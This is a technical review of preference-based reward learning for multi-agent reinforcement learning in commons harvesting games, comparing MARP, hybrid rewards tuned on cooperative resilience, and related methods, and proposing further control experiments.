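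They illustrate this with lone apples, which have no neighbouring apples to help their sites regrow. In two episodes with three agents each, the group harvests less when the agents eat lone apples than when they leave them. Joint-Episode lowers the reward for eating a lone apple because this action occurs only in the worse episode. Local-Trajectory also lowers it, since the agents' separate trajectories differ in the same way.

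The example is tidy because the agents within each episode behave alike. Suppose instead that they ate the following numbers of lone apples:

| Agent | Better episode | Worse episode |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 4 |
| Group | 1 | 6 |

Joint-Episode compares 1 lone apple with 6 and lowers the reward for eating one. Local-Trajectory makes three comparisons. Those for B and C lower the reward, but the one for A raises it, because A ate a lone apple in the better episode and none in the worse one. If nothing else differs between the trajectories, the reward that best fits these three labels is about −0.68 per lone apple. A larger penalty would worsen the fit to A's label more than it improved the fit to B's and C's. Joint-Episode has no opposing comparison here, so its penalty can keep growing, but more and more slowly.

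Caftory and colleagues acknowledge that these labels are coarse and may be noisy. They expect this to do limited harm in their game because agents that share a reward network tend to learn similar policies. If one agent in five were consistently greedy, its trajectories would still be labeled "better" whenever the other four made up for it.

### Collapse and recovery

Caftory and colleagues first trained agents on the individual reward. Their DQN agents repeated the collapse and recovery seen in 2017, but took many more training steps to settle than their PPO agents. The PPO agents collapsed and never recovered, whatever settings the researchers tried and however long they trained them.

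With MARP, the PPO agents escaped the collapse in both modes. The main results average five runs, all in the commons game, and show no consistent advantage for either mode. The direct comparison between MARP and DQN is weaker because it shows only one run of each.

They then compared the reward network's output when an agent ate nothing, when it ate an apple with no neighbouring apples, and when it ate one with apples on all four sides. The Joint-Episode network gave a lower reward for the lone apple than for the surrounded one, although nobody had programmed this distinction. The differences were statistically significant. For Local-Trajectory, the predicted rewards changed during training but did not differ significantly between the situations.

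This contrast between the modes may be smaller than it looks, because the two tests defined scarcity differently. For Local-Trajectory, an apple counted as lone if the agent could see no others, and as plentiful if it could see at least four others anywhere in its view. Four apples on the far side of the view do little for regrowth where the agent is eating, so a network could have learned about regrowth without clearly distinguishing these cases.

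The Local-Trajectory agents also avoided collapse without a measurable penalty for eating lone apples. Either the test failed to detect the penalty, or agents can avoid collapse for some other reason.

When trained on efficiency alone, Local-Trajectory groups harvested well, but equality declined steadily. When Caftory and colleagues ranked episodes by efficiency multiplied by equality, the collapse was worse at first, but both modes later kept equality high without reducing efficiency. Combining efficiency with peace or sustainability likewise improved the added metric without reducing efficiency. They had to train a new reward network for each objective but changed nothing else.

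They conclude that the network learned a group-level notion of equality. It can only have done so indirectly, because a single local view doesn't show how much each agent has eaten so far. It may, for example, have learned to give lower rewards for tagging other agents or crowding them out of a patch. A good test would be to check which visible behaviours it rewards less under the combined objective. Comparing identical views with different harvest histories would be less useful, because the network would always give them the same reward.

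### The selfish reward also fits the ranking

Under Joint-Episode, the individual reward that caused the collapse ranks every pair correctly by efficiency. If $\hat r$ is 1 whenever an agent eats an apple and 0 otherwise, its sum over all the agents is the group's total harvest, which is what the efficiency metric measures.

In the toy commons, a reward of 1 per apple, summed over the agents, correctly ranks mutual restraint first, one grabber second and mutual grabbing last. Yet an agent that maximises only its own share still gains by grabbing. Fitting the summed reward to the group's score therefore does not ensure that each agent's own reward is a good incentive.

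Local-Trajectory does penalize the individual reward in this example. Comparing each agent's trajectory across the three outcomes gives six pairs, and the individual reward orders two of them wrongly. For instance, the grabber gets 2.75 apples, more than the 2.5 it would get under mutual restraint, but the label ranks restraint higher. The inherited labels confuse the network about lone apples, but they can also help it by ranking an agent's trajectory lower when the agent profits while the group loses.

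Since the Joint-Episode agents avoided the collapse, their network must have learned a different one of the many rewards that fit. It may have used the number of apples in view as a shortcut. Well-stocked maps produce good harvests, so this number predicts efficiency, and agents rewarded for being near apples have some reason to leave them unpicked.

The published test cannot rule out that the network simply gives higher rewards in places with more apples. Such a network would also give a lower reward for eating a lone apple than for eating a surrounded one. To find out whether the network discourages eating lone apples, researchers would need to compare the reward for eating one with the reward for leaving it, from the same position. They could repeat the comparison for an apple with four neighbours.

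### Did the buffer help, or the reward?

Caftory and colleagues suggest that memory may explain why PPO fails with the individual reward but succeeds with MARP. PPO learns only from recent experience. In their set-up, it collects 512 steps, trains on them twice and discards them. Once all the agents are greedy, every new batch comes from a map stripped of resources, so the agents get no evidence that restraint would increase their reward. DQN reuses old experience, and MARP's buffer keeps episodes from before the collapse.

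The buffer could hold a useful number of such episodes. In the 2017 experiments, the healthy early phase lasted about 900 episodes. If a full buffer of 5,000 episodes included all 900 and the program drew pairs at random, about 30% of pairs would contain one early episode and one later one.

But DQN's stored experience trains the policy, whereas MARP's trains only the reward network, and its PPO agents still learn from recent steps alone. The evidence Caftory and colleagues cite is about training the policy on stored experience. It appears to be *Rewarded Region Replay (R3) for Policy Learning with Discrete Action Space*, by Li, Ma and Wang (2024), although their reference list gives a different title and authors. R3 keeps a PPO agent's successful runs and uses them to update its policy, correcting for how much the policy has changed since. It beat ordinary PPO in two grid worlds where a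 lone agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal. *Match or Replay* (2026) similarly adds stored successes to PPO's training data. In a commons, a stored success is less reliable, because it may have depended on other agents that have since become greedy.

Replay does not guarantee recovery either, since Wu and Silva's DQN agents collapsed and stayed there. Nor does escaping a collapse seem to require it. When Willis and colleagues gave selfish PPO agents a larger stake in one another's rewards, their harvests recovered without any store of old episodes. In their single-seed Harvest runs, Wei and colleagues found that agents with individual or inequity-averse rewards reached an early peak, declined and settled at a much lower level. Agents with their altruistic reward kept improving under the same learning algorithm, which has no replay buffer. These results make the reward the more likely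 explanation, but the following experiments would test it within MARP:

| Experiment | Result that would favour the reward | Result that would favour the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the buffer, but rank each agent's trajectories by its own harvest | The agents collapse | The agents recover |
| Freeze a trained reward network, delete the buffer, and train agents that have already collapsed | The agents recover | The agents stay collapsed |
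| Delete all episodes from before the collapse | The agents recover | The agents stay collapsed |

Unlike the other experiments, deleting the early episodes would test whether the network needs examples of a healthy commons to learn the reward. If the agents then failed to recover, the reward might still be what guides them, but the buffer's role would be to supply contrast for the ranking. Researchers could get the same benefit by recording some random episodes before training and keeping them permanently.

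### Labels for single agents

Other researchers have tried to divide credit more precisely, mostly in games where all the agents are on the same side. *Decoding Global Preferences* (Zhu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Multi-Agent Preference Transformer (MAPT). A Transformer is a network that learns which parts of a sequence matter to one another. MAPT uses one to model connections over time and between agents, so it can link one agent's action with a teammate's later success. MARP has no comparable mechanism, because its network scores each view and action separately.

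MAPT also has a different aim, which is to reconstruct the reward an expert would write for a task. The paper reports that the learned reward closely resembles such rewards. In a commons, this would only recover the selfish reward, whereas MARP's rankings express what the designer wants for the group.

MAPT's predictions failed to match the true reward when Kou, Li and colleagues (2025) applied it to a StarCraft combat task in *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization*. They attribute such failures partly to "global-local preference inconsistency", meaning that the better team can contain an agent that did worse than its counterpart in the other team. Agent A caused this problem in the lone-apple table.

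To address this, they add a label for each agent that compares its trajectories in the two episodes. They built datasets for 12 StarCraft maps by mixing good, medium and poor agents within teams, with two levels of quality for each map. They then trained policies directly on the preferences, giving more weight to the agents that had probably played well. This beat a standard learning algorithm with a MAPT reward on 21 of the 24 datasets, even though the MAPT reward also had the extra labels.

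Kou and colleagues could produce these labels easily because they knew which agents were running which policies. A designer ranking commons episodes doesn't know this, and can't use each agent's own harvest instead, because that would label the greediest agent as the best. Finer labels also require many more comparisons. For five agents and 1,000 steps, an earlier method that ranks the agents against one another at every step needs 20,000 comparisons per pair of episodes, while Kou and colleagues' method needs five.

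Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, drop the group label and give each agent its own evaluator, which can be a person or a simple program. The evaluator judges how well that agent played its role and helped the others. The method learns a reward for each agent and adds these into one team reward. In their tests, including a simulated phone production line, it performed about as well as training on the true reward.

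This approach suits teams whose members have different jobs, where ranking one agent against another would mean little. Mu and colleagues prove that it leads to a Nash equilibrium if the evaluators are consistent and a true team reward exists. In a commons, though, the evaluator would already have to know how much each agent's harvesting had harmed the resource, which is the credit assignment problem MARP is supposed to solve.

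A compromise is to learn from group labels but build the division among agents into the model. *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with a network that produces one reward signal for the team and one for each agent. *O-MAPL* (2025) skips the reward and learns a value for each agent, constrained so that what is best for each agent is also best for the group. It did well on cooperative benchmarks, but the paper states that games mixing cooperation and competition would need different methods. The commons game mixes both, since agents compete for apples while depending on one another's restraint.

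### What the data have to cover

More detailed labels cannot make up for behaviour missing from the data. In *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied how a learner can find a Nash equilibrium from a fixed set of ranked episodes. They proved that data covering only the equilibrium is not enough when there are several agents, although data covering the best policy can be enough when there is one.

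The toy commons shows why. If both agents hold back in every recorded episode, the data show that mutual restraint yields 2.5 each but not what an agent would get by grabbing alone. The data fit both a payoff of 2.25, which would make mutual restraint an equilibrium, and the actual payoff of 2.75, which means it isn't one.

Zhang and colleagues proved that "unilateral coverage" is sufficient. The data must cover the equilibrium and every way in which one agent could depart from it while the others carry on. This is far less than covering every combination of policies. If five agents each had ten possible policies, the requirements would be as follows:

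| Coverage | Policy combinations needed | Enough to find an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| The equilibrium only | 1 | No |
| The equilibrium and all single-agent departures | 46 | Yes |
| Every combination | 100,000 | Yes |

They measured the practical effect in several games. The clearest result came from Overcooked, in which two agents prepare food together. Each dataset had 960 trajectories in different proportions:

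| Experts | One expert with one weaker agent | Weaker agents | Random agents | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 239 |
| 50% | 25% | 0 | 25% | 222 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 | 25% | 35 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Replacing a third of the expert episodes with episodes of one expert and one weaker agent raised the return from 35 to 222. Data from experts alone was almost useless, because a ranking requires visible differences between better and worse play. But the mix made little difference in a simple game about covering landmarks. In a chasing game that required precise movement, the share of expert play mattered more than variety.

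The same experiments exposed a weakness in learned rewards that also affects MARP. Since rankings don't determine when rewards occur, a network can put the entire reward on a few steps. Zhang and colleagues found such spikes and added a penalty for sudden changes between neighbouring steps. This improved results in two of their four games and made little difference in the others. In a commons, such smoothing could make it harder for an agent to tell which action to avoid. Eating the last apple in a cluster takes one step, but smoothing would spread its penalty over the steps around it.

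This theory does not directly cover MARP. It assumes that every agent sees the full state and has its own label, while MARP's agents have partial views and share one label for the group. MARP also lets agents practise in the simulator, so they don't have to learn from the data how the world responds to their actions. But the reward network can only learn from differences between episodes in its buffer. It needs episodes in which most agents hold back and one does not, and these can appear only once the agents have learned a good deal of restraint.

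Early data can also be poor because agents hardly cooperate before training. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026), which applies preference learning to groups of language models, addresses this by keeping only the pairs whose better episode scored highest and collecting new pairs as the models improve. The commons game starts out more favourably because agents that move at random leave plenty of apples. Keeping only the best pairs there might fill the buffer with clumsy early episodes and leave out many of the failures that the network needs for comparison.

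Good coverage is more valuable when some labels are wrong. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, studied data in which an attacker has altered a fraction ε of the examples. They bounded the sum of what each agent could gain by deviating alone from the learned policies. If the data cover all the relevant features of the game, the bound grows almost in proportion to ε. With only unilateral coverage it grows with √ε, so reducing the corrupted share from 4% to 1% halves that part of the bound instead of cutting it by about three quarters. Both bounds also grow with the number of agents.

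Local-Trajectory mislabels some agents whenever the better group includes a greedy one, even though nobody has attacked MARP's labels. These errors favour the same kind of behaviour each time, so collecting more episodes would reduce ordinary noise but would not remove this bias.

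## What happened when individual, learned collective and hybrid rewards were tested?

MARP's agents trained on a learned reward alone, so its results don't show whether adding an individual reward would help. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* compares individual, learned collective and hybrid rewards. It first appeared in January 2026, and a revised version is under review at *IEEE Transactions on Computational Social Systems*. Agents with a hybrid reward ate the last apple less often and harvested more than agents with an individual reward. It is less clear how much of that improvement came from the ranking.

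### From random play to trained agents

Two agents share one tree of 16 apples on an 8 × 8 grid, and both see the whole grid. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues ran 500 episodes in which the agents moved at random for up to 1,000 steps. At step 500 the program removed apples with a fixed probability but always left at least one. The researchers ranked the episodes by cooperative resilience and fitted a reward function to the ranking.

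PPO agents then trained on three kinds of reward. The individual reward was 1 for each apple the agent ate and 0 otherwise. The collective reward was the learned reward for the current state, which was the same for both agents. The hybrid reward combined the collective reward with the agent's own reward for eating. Training on the learned rewards lasted 500 episodes of 1,000 steps, and the trained agents then faced the same kind of apple removal as before.

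The paper tests learned rewards in two designs, alone and in a hybrid, but its 27 combinations of reward model and learning objective cover only one of them. Testing all 27 rewards in both designs would require training 54 groups of agents. Since the paper describes tests of both designs and compares the best of each, 27 is probably the number of learned reward functions.

The number of candidates matters because chance raises the best score more in a larger search. If all the candidates were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best of 27 would score about 2.0 standard deviations above the average candidate, and the best of 54 about 2.3.

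### Why some agents ate too little

Several rewards fitted with the probabilistic objective led to high resilience but poor harvests, because the agents preserved the apples by eating few of them. The researchers called these policies overly conservative.

A purely collective reward can easily have this effect. It depends only on the current state, and none of the six hand-made features records eating. Eating an apple therefore brings no reward in itself, and may lower the reward by removing the apple.

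For example, suppose each standing apple adds 0.01 to both agents' reward at every step. An agent that eats an apple loses 0.01 per step until the apple regrows. With the regrowth times of the original commons game, and ignoring discounting and effects on neighbouring apples, the agent's gain or loss from eating is:

| Apple | Steps until it regrows | Collective reward only | Hybrid, with 1 for eating |
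|---|---|---|---|
| In a dense cluster | 10 | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| With one neighbour | 100 | −1 | 0 |
| Last apple, 500 steps left | Never | −5 | −4 |

The agent should never eat if it receives only the collective reward. With the hybrid reward, it should eat from dense clusters but leave the last apple, which is what a designer would want.

But the hybrid only works if the learned reward has a suitable scale. In this example, an agent would gain by eating the last apple if a standing apple were worth less than 0.002 per step, and would lose by eating even from a dense cluster if it were worth more than 0.1. The over-caution that the researchers saw with the probabilistic objective may have been because the weights kept growing during the Bradley–Terry fit. That explanation only works if those agents had hybrid rewards, since the scale of a purely collective reward doesn't affect the best policy.

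The resilience score and the data may also have contributed. A group that eats little with or without disruptions can still score well. The data came from random agents, which eat whatever they happen to walk into, so the episodes contain no examples of skilled harvesting to reward.

### How the researchers chose a hybrid

To avoid over-cautious agents, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues looked for configurations that combined high resilience, high cumulative reward, few last-apple events, and little variation between episodes. They report that one hybrid, which used the hand-made features and the hinge loss, consistently beat the alternatives on these criteria taken together. Its label, MPL-M1, probably stands for a mix of random and neighbouring pairs with a fixed margin of 1.

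This selection rule reintroduced the researchers' own judgement. The resilience ranking was meant to capture what was good for the group, but they rejected some high-scoring agents because they also wanted agents to harvest well, which the ranking did not reflect strongly enough.

The rule also gave the hybrid an advantage, because the hybrid was the best result of a large search, while the PPO baseline used its standard reward and QMIX received one correction. The later test used new disruptions, so the chosen reward is less likely to suit only one kind of shock. But if the researchers tested the same trained agents again, any luck in training carried over. Training the winning configuration several more times from new random starting points would show how large that effect was.

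### What the six learned weights suggest

All six hand-made features describe how many apples remain or how near and dense they are around each agent. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues interpret the signs of the learned weights as encouraging agents to stay near plentiful apples without competing directly for them.

Because the agents share this reward, both receive the value of the density around either one. An agent that strips the area around its partner therefore loses reward even if its own surroundings stay the same, so it bears some of the harm that it would ignore under an individual reward.

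The part about avoiding competition is harder to find in the features, because none of them measures the distance between the agents. With only one tree, a reward for being close to apples would tend to bring the agents together, so any pressure to spread out must be indirect. For example, two agents eating from the same side of the tree lower the apple density there, and each finds fewer apples.

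The agents' movements give some support to the idea that they spread out. The researchers mapped where each agent spent its time over 500 episodes:

| Training | Where the agents went |
|---|---|
| None (random movement) | Almost evenly across the grid |
| PPO, individual reward | Both in the bottom-left corner, competing for the same apples |
| QMIX | Both in the opposite corner |
| Hybrid reward | One over a wide area, the other along the right edge with little movement |

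Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues describe the hybrid agents' pattern as complementary specialization. *Resiliencia en sistemas multiagentes y la experiencia de un doctorado* (Chacón Chamorro, 2025), an earlier slide presentation by the paper's first author, showed a different pattern, in which agents trained with a mixed strategy each settled in their own corner. If the two patterns came from separate training runs with similar rewards, the reward may encourage agents to separate without determining which agent goes where.

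Separation between agents also doesn't guarantee that they share the harvest fairly. An agent that stays at the edge may eat far less than one that roams, or far more. Of the paper's four main measures (resilience, total consumption, episode length and last-apple events), only resilience reflects how the agents divided the harvest, and it combines that with other factors.

### Early results for different reward models

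Chacón Chamorro's slides also give the share of episodes in which the agents ate the last apple. Random agents did so in 59.8% of episodes and agents with the standard individual reward in 28.5%. The learned rewards mostly did better:

| Reward model | Hinge loss | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made features | 1.8% | 5.8% |
| Linear in the raw state | 4.2% | 39.5% |
| Neural network | 8.8% | 12.2% |

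Average consumption stayed about the same across the methods, so the drop in last-apple events did not come from eating much less.

These percentages are best treated as preliminary. It is unclear from the slides whether the learned rewards were collective or hybrid. The paper's corresponding comparison used 500 episodes, but two of these percentages, 28.5% and 39.5%, do not give a whole number of episodes out of 500. The slide figures may come from an earlier set of runs.

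If the figures are roughly right, the gap between the two objectives was 4 percentage points with the hand-made features and 35 with the raw state. Good features seem to make the method less sensitive to how the researcher fits the weights.

The baselines also differed from the 2017 game, where collapse came only once agents had learned to harvest efficiently. Here, agents trained on the individual reward still overused the apples, but random agents ate the last apple about twice as often. This is probably because the map is small and apples can occupy a quarter of its squares, so an agent moving at random keeps running into them.

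The dilemma may also be milder with only two agents. In Willis and colleagues' experiments, small groups of selfish agents kept the apples growing too.

### Three disruptions in one episode

For their main test, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues extended the episodes to 5,000 steps and used three kinds of disruption:

| Step | Disruption |
|---|---|
| 1,250 | The program removes apples |
| 2,500 | Apples regrow more slowly for a while |
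| 3,750 to 3,900 | One agent moves at random |

Only the apple removal resembled anything in the ranked episodes or the earlier test. Slower regrowth makes a previously safe harvest rate too high. When one agent moves at random, the other has to cope with a partner that no longer follows its learned policy, though only for 3% of the episode.

The researchers compared the hybrid agents with random agents, PPO agents trained on the individual reward, and QMIX agents. The QMIX agents at first learned to move to areas without apples, so the researchers raised their reward for eating from 1 to 10. They ran 500 episodes and used the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than those in another, to compare the methods. They adjusted the results for the number of comparisons so that, on average, at most 5% of the differences they called significant would be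 false positives.

| Measure | Against random | Against PPO | Against QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Hybrid significantly higher | Hybrid significantly higher | No significant difference |
| Apples eaten | Hybrid significantly higher | Hybrid significantly higher | Hybrid significantly higher |
| Episode length | Hybrid significantly longer | Hybrid significantly longer | Hybrid significantly longer |

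The hybrid agents ate the last apple in 66 of 500 episodes (13.2%). Allowing for random variation between episodes, the rate for these particular agents is roughly 10% to 16%. Most of their episodes reached the full 5,000 steps.

Much of the increase from the 1.8% in the slides to 13.2% could reflect the longer episodes, which give agents more time to eat the last apple. If the earlier episodes lasted 1,000 steps and the risk per step stayed constant, 1.8% would grow to 8.7% over 5,000 steps, and the rate for the individual reward would grow from 28.5% to 81%. The new disruptions may also have made the test somewhat harder for the hybrid agents.

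The comparison with QMIX is the weakest part of the result. Resilience defined the ranking, so the learned reward should have improved it most directly. A shortage of episodes probably doesn't explain the weakness, because 500 episodes per method would usually have been enough to detect a difference of about 0.08 if the scores varied about as much as they did in the researchers' larger test.

One possible reason is that the QMIX agents, which ate less and had shorter episodes, did about equally badly with and without disruptions. If so, the hybrid agents managed the resource better, but the resilience score did not reflect this.

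If each method was tested with only one trained pair of agents across all 500 episodes, the significance tests show that this particular hybrid pair beat the other pairs, but not how often a newly trained hybrid pair would.

### Four agents on a larger map

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues then tried a 16 × 16 grid with four agents and three trees. A tree disappeared for good once the agents had eaten all the apples around it, and regrowth could bring the total back to only 16 apples, the equivalent of one tree. They ran each method for 50 episodes of up to 2,000 steps and removed apples at step 300.

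The researchers kept the configuration that had performed best on the small grid but learned a new reward from 400 random episodes on the new map. The old weights could not have been reused unchanged because the features include a distance and a density for each agent. The test therefore shows that the method worked on a second map, but not whether a learned reward can transfer between maps.

The table gives their averages, with standard deviations where they report a spread. The last row divides average consumption by average episode length:

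| | Hybrid | PPO, individual reward | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | 0.889 ± 0.395 | 0.814 ± 0.469 | 0.274 ± 0.293 |
| Apples eaten | 22.9 ± 4.8 | 16.7 ± 4.5 | 14.5 ± 3.5 |
| Episode length | 1,923 ± 263 | 1,450 ± 625 | 760 ± 361 |
| Last-apple events | 6 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Apples eaten per 1,000 steps | 11.9 | 11.5 | 19.1 |

The consumption figures are probably per agent. Three full trees hold 48 apples, and the random groups ate everything left in every episode, so a total of 14.5 is unlikely.

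The hybrid agents had far fewer last-apple events than PPO. Even with only 50 episodes per method, the plausible range for the share of episodes with such an event is about 6% to 24% for the hybrid agents and 37% to 63% for PPO. The hybrid agents' collapses also came later. If all the other episodes ran to step 2,000, the six hybrid episodes that ended early lasted about 1,360 steps on average, compared with 900 for PPO.

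The larger harvest comes almost entirely from this longer survival. The hybrid agents ate 37% more apples than the PPO agents in episodes that were 33% longer, so they harvested at nearly the same rate. Random agents ate fastest and ran out soonest. Consumption, episode length and last-apple events aren't independent confirmations of the result, because eating the last apple ends the episode and stops further consumption.

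The researchers found that the hybrid's gains over PPO in episode length and cumulative reward were statistically significant, but its gain in resilience was not. Resilience scores varied so much that detecting a true difference of 0.075 would usually take more than 500 episodes per method. The test therefore neither confirms nor rules out a modest improvement. This comparison did not include QMIX, the one baseline that had matched the hybrid's resilience on the small grid.

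In the first version of their abstract, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues wrote that the hybrid strategy would "significantly improve robustness under disruptions". In the revised abstract, they instead emphasise sustained behaviour, fewer collapses and preserved performance, which is closer to the test results.

In the larger test, random groups ate the last apple in all 50 test episodes, so most of the 400 ranked episodes probably ended in collapse too. Encouragingly, the researchers still learned a useful reward from the ranked episodes, apparently by comparing bad outcomes with worse ones.

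But the same fact suggests a simpler explanation for part of the longer survival. Differences in episode length could have added a positive constant to the learned reward, which would reward agents for surviving whether or not they had learned anything about apples.

### Is the evaluation circular?

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues used resilience both to rank the episodes and to judge the trained agents. They argue that this is not directly circular, because during training the agents receive only the inferred reward, which depends on the current state and not on the episode's resilience score.

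The reply is right about training. An agent cannot exploit a flaw in a score it never receives, unless the learned reward has inherited the flaw. This may have happened with the over-cautious agents, since they scored well on resilience while harvesting little.

The higher resilience score doesn't fully answer the objection about evaluation. It shows that the learned reward conveyed some of what the ranking measured, but it can't show that the ranking measured the right thing. The other results help only partly, because consumption and the number of apples left are both components of the resilience score, and eating the last apple reduces the number left to zero. The researchers also used three of the four main measures, or close equivalents, to choose the winning configuration.

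Resilience showed the weakest gain, with no significant difference from QMIX on the small grid or from PPO on the large one. This suggests that circularity did not drive the results, since it should have made the gain in resilience the clearest. The improvements in survival and harvest are more convincing because a designer would care about them even without the resilience score. An outside measure, such as the stock remaining at the end of an episode or a human judgement of which episodes went better, would give a cleaner test.

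### Did the ranking do the work?

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues acknowledge that the prior knowledge in the hand-made features explains part of the hybrid's success, but they argue that the features are not enough without weights learned from the ranking.

The six features need weights to form a reward, and the choice of weights matters. A large negative weight on the number of apples, for example, would encourage agents to destroy the tree. But a designer could guess that apples left on the tree are good and give them a small positive weight. The main text reports no hybrid with hand-set weights, so it doesn't show whether fitting the weights to 500 ranked episodes works better than such a guess.

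The evidence is mixed. In the slides, both ways of fitting the hand-made features gave far lower last-apple rates than the individual reward, which suggests that these features work with a range of weights. With the hinge loss, the linear reward on the raw state did almost as well, with a last-apple rate of 4.2%, although nobody had designed features for it. This result favours the ranking, but a linear reward can achieve it by assigning value to apples on the tree, which a designer could also do by hand.

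The individual part of the hybrid reward needs its own comparison, but the researchers do not report PPO agents trained on a plain team reward or on a fixed mixture of individual and team rewards. Such mixtures can make restraint more rewarding for each agent in the toy commons, and they helped Willis and colleagues' PPO agents succeed in a grid world where they had otherwise failed. QMIX is designed for a shared reward, but it can't replace this comparison because it uses a different learning algorithm and its reward for eating was ten times larger.

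Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues list several limits themselves. They left out more recent cooperative learning methods, tested few agents, and gave those agents a view of the whole grid. They expect larger environments to require more computation and advise caution in generalising. They also stress that they are proposing a way to find useful rewards, which other researchers could combine with many learning algorithms, rather than a new algorithm. This is a fair defence against the complaint that they tested too few algorithms. It makes comparisons with other rewards more important, though, and several of these would be straightforward:

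| Additional PPO agents | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|
| Individual reward plus a hand-set bonus for every apple left | Whether the ranking is better than a simple guess |
| The same hybrid, fitted to a randomly shuffled ranking | Whether the order of the episodes matters |
| Team reward, and mixtures of team and individual reward | Whether a learned collective term is better than a plain sum |
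| Individual reward plus a constant per step | Whether agents are only prolonging the episode |
| Individual reward multiplied by a tuned constant | Whether the size of the reward explains the gain |

The last comparison is worth taking seriously because, in Mohamed and colleagues' control experiment, rescaling an agent's own reward was enough to raise the harvest considerably. The shuffled ranking would be especially informative because it keeps the features, the objective and the individual reward the same. It would also take little extra work, since the researchers could reuse their 500 episodes and would only have to refit the weights and retrain the agents.

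## If well-being can be measured, why not optimise it directly?

In both 2026 studies, a formula, not a person, ranked the episodes by how well the group had fared. A researcher who can compute resilience or efficiency for every episode could give the agents that number as their reward. This would avoid the weaknesses of an inferred reward, which has a partly arbitrary scale and can be a bad incentive even when it fits the ranking perfectly. It would also keep information that a ranking loses. Scores of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.10 become first, second and third, which doesn't show that the third episode was far worse than the other two.

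Most of the good replies to this objection support giving agents a reward at every step, but they don't show that the reward should come from a ranking.

### One number for thousands of actions

A score for the whole episode arrives only at the end. Caftory and colleagues train their PPO agents with a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 of an immediate one. An agent rewarded only at the end of a 1,000-step episode would have almost no incentive at the start to protect the apples.

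Removing the discount solves that problem but leaves a lot of noise. Suppose five agents take 1,000 actions each, and every action randomly adds 1 to the score or subtracts 1 from it. The score has a standard deviation of about 71, but changing one action from harmful to helpful raises it by only 2. Detecting that difference at two standard errors would take about 20,000 episodes. Real agents need far fewer because they learn about kinds of actions rather than each action separately, but the signal is still weak.

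Some well-being scores are easier than others to turn into a reward at each step. A researcher can reward efficiency apple by apple, which gives the ordinary team reward. If a program can compute another score partway through an episode, each step's reward can be the change in that score since the previous step. Total harvest multiplied by equality suits this approach, because a program can compute it at any step. Cooperative resilience is harder to divide between steps, because its formula depends on when each indicator reached its lowest point. The running score would jump whenever a new low moved the boundary between failure and recovery.

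Giving the score in instalments removes the wait for the score, but the consequences of eating a lone apple still take time to appear. A learned reward can penalize the act itself, as the Joint-Episode version of MARP may have done. This is an advantage, but it does not depend on rankings.

### Undisturbed runs and shared rewards

Cooperative resilience also requires an undisturbed run for comparison, so each score takes a lot of computation. But Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues needed these scores for their ranking too. They scored 500 episodes and then trained each group of agents for another 500. Training directly on the score for 500 episodes would have needed about the same number of scores. The ranking saves computation only if it is reused, as Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues did for all their reward models, or if direct training takes more episodes. Direct training probably would take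 more, since each agent would get 500 rewards over 500 episodes instead of 500,000.

The undisturbed run causes a more serious problem for direct optimisation. Resilience is measured relative to that run, so a group that always does badly can still score well. If the researcher repeated the run with each new policy, training could push agents to do worse when nothing goes wrong. A fixed baseline would prevent this. The ranked episodes came from agents that moved at random and weren't trying to raise any score, so they probably contained little deliberate exploitation of this flaw. Agents trained on the learned reward can still exploit its errors, but these differ from the flaw in the resilience measure.

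A third objection to optimising well-being directly is that every agent gets the same reward, whatever it did. This can't justify the method of Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues, because their learned reward is also identical for both agents. It is a better argument for MARP, whose network gives each agent a reward for its own view and action. Even so, a researcher could turn a direct score into separate rewards by computing a difference reward for each agent, which requires rerunning the episode without that agent.

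### Regressing the score onto single steps

Researchers can get a reward for every step without using rankings. Return decomposition fits a reward function so that its sum over an episode predicts the episode's score. With ρ(τ) for the score of trajectory τ, the simplest version minimises the squared errors:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{\tau}\left(\rho(\tau)-\sum_{s\in\tau}R(s;\theta)\right)^2 .$$

Regression can use the same data, reward model and later training as the ranking method, with only the loss changed. *Latent Reward* (2024) traces this approach to RUDDER, a 2019 method for long-delayed rewards. The RUDDER paper also analysed when redistributing rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. If the predicted rewards add up exactly to the score in every possible episode, a policy that maximises their expected sum also maximises the expected score.

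The earlier worked update shows how close the two losses can be. The better episode had summed features of (12, 3) for apples and crowding, the worse one had (5, 6), and their scores were 0.85 and 0.55. The losses differ in what they require of the gap between the two predicted totals:

| Loss | Required gap |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | As large as possible |
| Hinge, with the score difference as margin | At least 0.30 |
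| Regression | Exactly 0.30 |

If the reward includes a constant to account for the general level of the scores, the smallest weights that fit both scores exactly are about (0.036, −0.016). They point in the same direction as the first Bradley–Terry step, rewarding apples and penalizing crowding. Without a constant, the only exact solution is about (0.060, 0.041), which rewards crowding. The weighted features alone must then add up to scores well above zero, and crowding is one of the few features available.

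Unlike rankings, regression fixes the scale of the learned reward, so a designer who builds a hybrid can at least say how many apples a given amount of resilience is worth. It also fixes the constant added at each step, even if all the episodes have the same length. Fixing that constant may not make it more meaningful, because its value depends on where the score's zero is. Resilience scores are positive, so the fit would tend to include a small bonus for survival.

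Dividing the score among agents needs more care. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first splits the episode's reward over time and then over agents:

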